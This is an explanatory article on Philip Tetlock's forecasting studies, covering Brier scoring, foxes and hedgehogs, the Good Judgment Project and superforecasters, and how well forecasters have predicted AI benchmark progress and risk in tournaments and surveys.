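# Tetlock's forecasting studies and their use in forecasting AI progress and risk

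## How Tetlock scored expert predictions, and what he found

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent about four decades measuring how well people predict political and economic events. From 1984 to 2004 he collected numerical forecasts from professional experts and compared them with what happened. In 2011 he began a much larger project with volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, which tried to improve forecasts as well as measure them. Researchers studying how fast artificial intelligence will advance and how dangerous it will be have since used his scoring methods, tournament format and some of his best forecasters.

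Tetlock's work starts from the problem that nobody can check ordinary predictions. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, give the example of a warning that some outcome "might happen" if a government takes a certain path, all else equal. All else is never equal, and "might" can mean 10% or 90% depending on who is talking. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and found that many were too loosely worded to judge. To be checkable, a forecast needs a probability, a deadline and an outcome that anyone can look up. Judging a forecaster also takes many forecasts, because if an event given a 70% chance fails to happen, that alone is very little evidence about the forecaster's skill.

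### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which G. W. Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all of a person's forecasts. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

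This version of the scale runs from 0 to 1. Some researchers add the squared gaps for both outcomes, the event happening and the event not happening, which doubles every score and extends the scale to 2. The Good Judgment Project did this, so its 90% forecasts scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't. Anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which scale the researchers used.

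A single average hides why a forecaster did well or badly. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

= (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here N is the number of forecasts, and group k contains the nₖ forecasts with stated probability fₖ. The share of events in group k that happened is ōₖ, and the share of all events that happened is ō.

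Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a set of events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution, which Tetlock called discrimination in his 2005 book, is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. Variability depends only on the events. Mellers and colleagues illustrate it with rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. A raw Brier score therefore means little without knowing which questions were asked.

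Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, and three of the ten happen. Forecaster A knows the base rate (how often such events have happened in the past) and says 30% every time. A's score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Forecaster B says 80% for four of the events, three of which happen, and 10% for the other six, none of which happen. B's score is (3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.082.

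| | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Forecaster B | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.082 |

A's calibration is perfect, but A's forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. B's calibration is slightly off, since 75% of the "80%" events happened and none of the "10%" events did, but B mostly identified which events would happen. Resolution is also useless without calibration. A forecaster who gave 0% to the three events that happened and 100% to the seven that did not would have separated the two groups perfectly and earned the highest resolution possible for these events (0.21), but would still get the worst possible Brier score, 1.

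The Brier score is also "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes an event has probability p and reports q, their expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Scoring by the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and a better score of 0.30 for reporting 100%.

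Several other scoring rules are also proper, including the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens and −ln(1 − f) when it does not. It penalizes ordinary mistakes much as the Brier score does but penalizes extreme ones far more, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. The choice between the two scores therefore matters most for forecasts of rare disasters.

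### Twenty years of expert forecasts

Tetlock published his long study in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Its 284 participants made their living by commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. They included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead and offered three possible outcomes. For example, experts judged whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. They divided ten points among the three outcomes.

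That format probably explains why sources disagree about the size of the study. A press account quoted in the blog post *the dismal performance* (2010) gives 82,361 predictions, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives some 28,000 and Tetlock and colleagues give about 29,000. Dividing 82,361 by three gives roughly 27,450, so the large number seems to count every probability an expert wrote down, and the small ones the questions answered. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it leaves a difference of a thousand or so unexplained.

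Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. He offered no prize for accuracy and announced no winners. The study therefore measured how experts forecast when they have little to gain or lose from being accurate, and Tetlock and colleagues later acknowledged that he had not designed it to bring out the experts' best work.

The experts were poorly calibrated and tended to be overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in 2017 that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A review of his later popular book, *Superforecasting*, reports that about 15% of the events experts had given little or no chance happened.

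Knowing the subject helped much less than one would expect. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields on the same questions. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes Tetlock as concluding that, past a bare minimum, knowledge of world politics adds more to a forecaster's confidence than to their accuracy. Years of experience made no visible difference either.

According to Collins's summary, a simple rule that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and more elaborate time-series models beat them by a wide margin. Someone who knew the base rates and always predicted the most common outcome would also have beaten them. Bayesian Investor reasonably points out that it is easy to see how an elaborate model would use a series of inflation figures, but much harder to see what numbers it would use for the end of apartheid. The experts did easily beat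 the Berkeley undergraduates whom Tetlock used as a stand-in for unsophisticated forecasters.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and excuses

Better experts differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from Isaiah Berlin, who took them from the Greek poet Archilochus. Hedgehogs know one big thing, work within one tradition and stretch its central idea to cover every case, while foxes know many small things, draw on several traditions and tolerate contradictions. The division cut across politics, with hedgehogs including free-marketeers, socialists and people who expected environmental collapse. Foxes scored better on both calibration and resolution. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock adds that the tenacity the media like in pundits tends to go with worse forecasting.

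Part of the difference came from how people reacted to surprises. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far a person should shift their beliefs after an unexpected result, given the odds they stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes shifted their beliefs about 59% as far as the rule required and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises the hedgehogs shifted in the wrong direction.

The foxes' own weakness was that they could imagine too many ways for things to happen. Tetlock asked some participants to break a question into many detailed scenarios and give each one a probability. When he simply asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Once he split the question into combinations of election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the experts' totals averaged 1.58, and the foxes' averaged 2.09. Forecasters usually finish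 such an exercise by scaling the probabilities down so that they add up to 1. When the foxes did this, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', because extreme mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. So the reason to prefer foxes mostly disappears for someone who can average many forecasts instead of relying on a single adviser.

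When their predictions failed, both foxes and hedgehogs used several defences, hedgehogs more than foxes. Some experts said the outcome they predicted had almost happened. Others said it would still happen, only later than they had expected. Still others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was safer to overestimate a danger than to miss it. As he was finishing the book, Tetlock saw the same defences in the debate over Iraq. Supporters of the 2003 invasion said that the missing weapons would still be found, or that it had been prudent to assume they were there.

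Any of these excuses may be true in a particular case, but experts used them selectively, which counts against them. Experts often said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none of them made the same allowance for other people's. When Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for the excuses, the hedgehogs still trailed. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. Some who began the study confident in their forecasting finished it sounding like radical sceptics about whether anyone could forecast at all.

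### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

The study became famous through a joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock had used the image himself, and later regretted how widely it spread. Tetlock and Gardner correct it in *Superforecasting* (2015), writing that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts beat chance most easily on questions one year out, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. One group, the foxes, had modest but real foresight throughout. During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove cited the book as a reason to discount experts. Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

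The chimpanzee is also harder to beat than it sounds, because an expert who knows a good deal can still lose to it by being overconfident. In the study, it stood for a forecaster who gave each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. Averaged over the three outcomes, that forecaster's Brier score is always 0.222, and lower scores are better. Suppose an expert picks the right outcome half the time, which is much better than chance, but always puts 90% on the pick and 5% on each alternative. This expert scores 0.288 and loses to the chimpanzee. If the expert instead put 50% on each pick, matching their actual accuracy, and 25% on each alternative, the score would be 0.208, a narrow win.

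The economist Bryan Caplan made a related objection on Econlib (2007). He argued that the questions were too hard for experts, because Tetlock had deliberately left out "dumb questions" that every expert would get right, and too easy for the chimpanzee, because it chose from a short list of sensible answers. He is right that the study doesn't measure how much experts know in general. But his objection doesn't explain why experts did worse than simple extrapolation rules on the same questions. The comparison with those rules is more damaging to experts than the one with the chimpanzee, and more useful, since anyone can look up a base rate.

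### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The 2005 book did not test whether forecasts beyond five years are hopeless, though readers often thought it showed they were. Tetlock had also asked a few much longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

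They looked at two things that change slowly. One was whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The other, which Tetlock asked about only in 1997, was whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Participants gave a probability for each case within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven specialists in proliferation and nine in borders and secession. The Brier scores below use the 0-to-1 scale and are averaged over all three time spans.

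| | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate every time | "No change" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly more accurate than the other forecasters, and nearly all of their advantage came from resolution (0.046 against 0.023). In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did acquire nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50%, the forecast was a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the specialists were no more accurate than the others. Both groups still beat the base rate, which was a demanding benchmark because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from outcomes over the forecast period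 that no forecaster could have known.

This is some of the only systematic evidence of skill at such long range, but it is weak. There were few specialists, and they were classed as such from their own descriptions of their careers. They had roughly a minute per country. Forecasters answered on a scale with ten-point steps and were told to round very small chances down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that they made it easier to find skill by choosing topics on which forecasters stood a fair chance. Only three countries on the list changed their nuclear status in the whole period: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The specialists still have an advantage when only those three are counted as hard cases, but a result that depends on three countries could easily have come out differently.

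In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the proliferation specialists said 5% on average and the others said 13%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come before 2007, Tetlock and colleagues calculate, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Because history ran only once, nobody can tell from the result whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky. For catastrophes of this kind the researchers recommend the logarithmic score, because it penalizes false reassurance much more heavily than the Brier score does. The two groups' longer-range estimates were nearly the same, at around 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years, so their track records could not help anyone choose between them.

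Both the main study and the follow-up were observational. Tetlock recorded experts' forecasts and looked for traits that went with accuracy. Foxes may forecast better because of how they think, or because they also tend to be more careful with numbers, or being wrong in public may turn some hedgehogs into foxes, and the data fit all three explanations. Tetlock also couldn't tell how much better his experts would have done with training, regular feedback or a reason to care about the score. Finding out would require assigning forecasters to different conditions at random, which he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers began doing in 2011.

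## The Good Judgment Project's experiments, 2011–2015

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, opened a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) to get more accurate forecasts of world events. IARPA funded the tournament and chose the questions, and five university-based teams competed. Each team recruited its own forecasters, combined their answers however it liked and submitted a probability for every open question every day. IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and another whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, so the tournament tested much shorter-range forecasts than Tetlock's earlier study did.

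Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won easily. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best combined forecast was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the other teams by 40%. IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second season (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

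### Training and teams

Mellers and colleagues describe the first two seasons, which ran from September 2011 to April 2013 and covered 199 questions. The first season began with 2,246 volunteers. Of these, 653 traded in prediction markets, and the researchers reported the traders' results separately. The other 1,593 stated probabilities directly and could revise them until a question closed. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. Each earned $150 for the first season and $250 for the second regardless of performance, so the only reward for accuracy was a place on the leaderboard.

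The researchers randomly assigned the 1,593 participants to nine groups, one for each combination of three training conditions and three ways of working. Some people received no training. Others took a module of about 45 minutes, either on imagining a wider range of futures ("scenario training") or on using base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence ("probability training"). Some forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. In the second season the researchers tested only probability training and teamwork, which had worked best, against no training and working alone.

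Random assignment let the researchers attribute differences between the groups to training and teamwork rather than to the kind of person who signs up for them. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so the main analysis compared each person with others who had answered the same question. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy in both seasons. The table gives average Brier scores for second-season questions that stayed open for at least a month. Scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

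| Second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams of superforecasters (the first season's top 60) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork made more difference than training. Trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week and the same by the last. But some of the "untrained" people had taken scenario training the year before, which would hide part of the benefit. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that over the whole tournament, the 45-minute training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year.

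The researchers designed the training to correct biases such as overconfidence, but it seems to have worked mainly by reducing noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgments. A later statistical analysis separated noise from bias and from the amount of information people had gathered. More than half of the improvement from training, from teamwork and from the elite teams came from reducing noise. There was also little overconfidence to correct. Across three seasons and 494,552 forecasts, Moore and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%, and by 1% among people who had both training and a team. The volunteers did worst when they were certain early. When they said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

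### Superforecasters

After the first season the researchers named the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. In the second season the superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. They also made more forecasts per question (7.8, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone) and answered more questions (95 each, compared with 61 in ordinary teams). Frequent revision helps explain their good scores near the end of a question, but it is a poor explanation for their large lead in the first week.

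Superforecasters were better calibrated than everyone else, but Mellers and colleagues attribute their accuracy in large part to resolution. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, later compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of a public forecasting site on the same 108 questions. The superforecasters assigned an average probability of 74% to outcomes that happened and 12% to outcomes that did not, compared with 68% and 16% for the public users. Karvetski worked for Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' services. The comparison also somewhat overstates the superforecasters' advantage, because the average public user answered fewer than three of the questions.

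With so many entrants, some people were bound to finish near the top by luck. But about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If scores were pure luck, someone in the top 2% one year would have a 2% chance of finishing there the next, and only about one of the 60 would repeat. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

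Ordinary volunteers also differed consistently in accuracy. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, ranked forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, then followed the best 100 and the worst 100 through the remaining 174. The best group stayed ahead by about half a standard deviation on average. Part of that gap probably reflects training and teamwork, which the best group likely had more often. Scores on intelligence and political knowledge tests correlated with accuracy at only about 0.2. The average superforecaster has an IQ just under 115, or about the 80th percentile, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016).

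The superforecasters had skill, but the design cannot show how much of their later success came from the people and how much from the elite teams, because all 60 top performers joined an elite team and nobody else did. There are signs that the teams mattered. The first season's winners must have been somewhat lucky as well as good, and with a correlation of 0.65 they would be expected to keep roughly two-thirds of their lead. As a group they kept all of it, even though some individuals dropped out of the top 2%. Something apparently made up for the lost luck, perhaps talented teammates, the flattering title or the extra effort that both encouraged. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share news and question one another.

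To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to pick a larger group of top performers and promote only a random half of them. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how superforecasters would have done without the title, or how ordinary forecasters would have done with it. The project concluded in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

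### Combining many forecasts into one

IARPA scored each team's combined forecast, so the method of combining forecasts mattered as much as the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues credit better recruitment, training and teamwork with gains of roughly 10% each, and better statistical aggregation with a further 35% over a plain average.

The project began with means and medians, which cancel out individual errors. It then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Finally it "extremised" the result, pushing it away from 50% and towards 0 or 1. A simple formula for this turns an average forecast p into

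pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1 that researchers can tune on settled questions. With a = 2, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84.

Extremising can make a combined forecast more confident than the forecasters themselves, which makes sense when they know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, because neither person has seen the other's evidence. If both had read the same news story, there would be only one piece of evidence and 70% would be right. Extremising to 84% would then be overconfident, and over many such questions it would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23 (on the 0-to-1 scale).

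The project's data fit this account. Heavy extremising worked best for large crowds of people forecasting alone. Ordinary teams needed less, because their members had already shared much of what they knew, and superforecaster teams needed none.

The formula can also go wrong on rare events, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% rather than away from the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two people have separate evidence that moves each to 30%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 62%, but the formula with a = 2 lowers their 30% average to 16%. Mellers and colleagues warn in their 2023 article that extremising can backfire for events that follow a power law, in which a few huge cases dwarf the rest, because the historical record may look deceptively calm.

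### The method taught in *Superforecasting*

Tetlock and Gardner turned the project's lessons into practical advice in *Superforecasting*. They tell forecasters to begin by breaking a question into parts. One tournament question was whether French or Swiss investigators would find raised levels of polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains. A careful forecaster asked whether polonium would still be detectable years after his death and how it could have got there, including by contamination after he died. A forecaster who asked only whether Israel had poisoned him would be answering a different question.

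Next, the forecaster takes the outside view, starting from the base rate of similar cases before looking at the details of this one. After that, the forecaster should update often, usually in small steps. On another tournament question, these two habits led to a bad score. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a deadly clash. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have earned, and did worse than untrained people working alone (1.31). One miss is weak evidence against the method, since events with a chance of 15%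 to 20% should happen about one time in six.

The evidence for the three pieces of advice is uneven. The researchers tested the outside view in a randomized experiment, but only as part of probability training that included several other tips, so nobody knows how much it contributed. The evidence for small updates is correlational. Karvetski found that superforecasters made almost 11 forecasts per question and moved by 3.6 percentage points at a time, while public users made 2.8 and moved by 5.9. Good forecasters may update this way because they follow the news closely, and copying the habit without following the news might achieve little. Breaking questions up can backfire, as it did when the experts in Tetlock's earlier study split a question into many scenarios.

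### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The project's most famous result is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. The figure comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who got it from an unnamed participant in the project. Karvetski repeated the figure in 2021.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of studies comparing the two groups, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research call the claim a misconception. The best available data come from a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the tournament, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran on their classified network. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method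 was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

That method combined forecasts from a large pool of mostly ordinary volunteers, not just superforecasters, gave more weight to those with better records and extremised the result. Goldstein and colleagues picked it after the fact from about twenty methods, although several others came within 2% of it. Leech and Yagudin at first described the winning side as superforecasters, and corrected this after readers objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment Inc., have since confirmed that no data compare superforecasters directly with the analysts' market. In the year after the one Goldstein and colleagues studied, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the project's best method, which is indirect evidence that they would have beaten the analysts too.

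Much of the 34.7% gap probably came from the way the project combined forecasts. Its own prediction market, which didn't use the special algorithm, did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of its volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. If the agencies had polled their analysts and combined the forecasts in the same way, they might have closed much of the gap.

It is also unclear how well the market represented expert analysts. Traders chose which questions to answer, and as one commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review pointed out, a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on questions about the rouble. It is still impressive that volunteers without access to secrets, combined with a good algorithm, outperformed a market of people with that access. But the result doesn't show that a good forecaster beats an expert on the expert's own subject. Leech and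 Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work on infectious disease. The forecasters' advantage in that study was about 3%.

The agencies made little use of either system. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the analysts' market or the ACE tournament. The market had collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one interviewee estimated that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from polls like the project's into finished reports. They most often blamed the low use on bureaucratic politics (60%) and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities (56%).

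### Finding good forecasters sooner

To find superforecasters, the project needed thousands of volunteers, more than 100 questions and about nine months for those questions to resolve. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) argue in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* that a different scoring method can shorten the wait.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill. Past accuracy was generally the best guide, while credentials and other marks of expertise were among the weakest. The closest substitute for past accuracy was agreement with the crowd. In "proxy scoring", researchers measure the squared gap between a person's forecast and the crowd's combined forecast, without waiting for the outcome. If the crowd's forecast is 30%, a forecast of 35% gets a penalty of 0.0025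 and one of 80% gets 0.25.

Proxy scoring rates forecasters by how close they come to the crowd's combined forecast. That forecast is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members, so people who repeatedly and independently come close to it tend to be good forecasters. Researchers can use proxy scores even on questions that will not be resolved for decades. But someone who sees what the crowd has missed gets a bad proxy score until the outcome is known, and if the whole crowd shares a mistake, the people who share it most closely get the best scores.

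## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

The Good Judgment Project asked forecasters about politics, economics and war, usually a few months ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed its results for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, looking for lessons on forecasting AI. He warned that the evidence might not carry over to technological progress or to longer time spans. It might carry over because little of the project's advice is specific to geopolitics, and people who were accurate on one type of question tended to be accurate on others. But those types were defined by region, answer format and time span, and all the questions were about world affairs.

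Kokotajlo listed past performance in the same broad domain first among the factors that correlate with accuracy, but few people forecasting AI could point to such a record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that the field still lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

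Forecasters did badly in the early contests. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had the forecasting firm Hypermind run one on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57%, but the best system scored about 68%.

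In a later tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, forecasters again underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Their average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's settled questions of the same format.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

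In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, began the largest test so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over about four months, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years, and others were about events many decades away. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 were known.

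Four of those outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. The institute published the probability each group had given to what happened in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
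| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The last column shows how strongly each outcome favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'. Someone who had thought the two groups equally trustworthy about the Olympiad should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Their Brier scores on that question differ little, at 0.95 for the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% and 0.84 for the experts' 8.6%, and both are close to the worst possible score of 1.

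All four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected in 2022. A forecaster who underestimated that progress was likely to miss on all four. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore probably much nearer to a single ratio than to the product of the four, about 65 to 1, which would be correct only if the outcomes were independent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

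Individual participants were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the "no change" rule but not the trend rule.

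Climate technology is one area where the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their subjects, and not only knowledge of them.

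The superforecasters' habit of starting from the outside view can explain at most part of their misses. Dramatic breakthroughs are rare in most fields, so a forecaster who starts from the base rate of breakthroughs will give a low probability to an Olympiad gold medal. That is consistent with superforecasters expecting less progress than the experts in both AI and climate technology. But a simple bias towards the status quo would have made them underestimate progress in climate technology too, and they overestimated it.

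The outside view can also give different forecasts depending on the base rate. A forecaster can look at how often breakthroughs happen or at how fast benchmark scores have been rising, and the second usually gives a much higher forecast for AI. The superforecasters may have gone wrong in their choice of base rate rather than in using the outside view.

### Later checks

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared their median answers with the outcomes.

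| | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

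Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right and one was too high. This accuracy is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the organisers then updated the figures they showed respondents. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that some respondents had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating from its past scores.

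The forecasters did worse on outcomes other than benchmark scores. Revenue was nearly double their forecast. They also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by.

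The respondents were unusual in that most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Paying attention to the field may have helped the respondents more than believing in rapid change did.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a longer exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*. Over three years, it is asking experts, superforecasters and members of the public questions about AI. The institute had to correct its first report on the panel, in which it had treated predictions of what other people would later conclude as ordinary probabilities.

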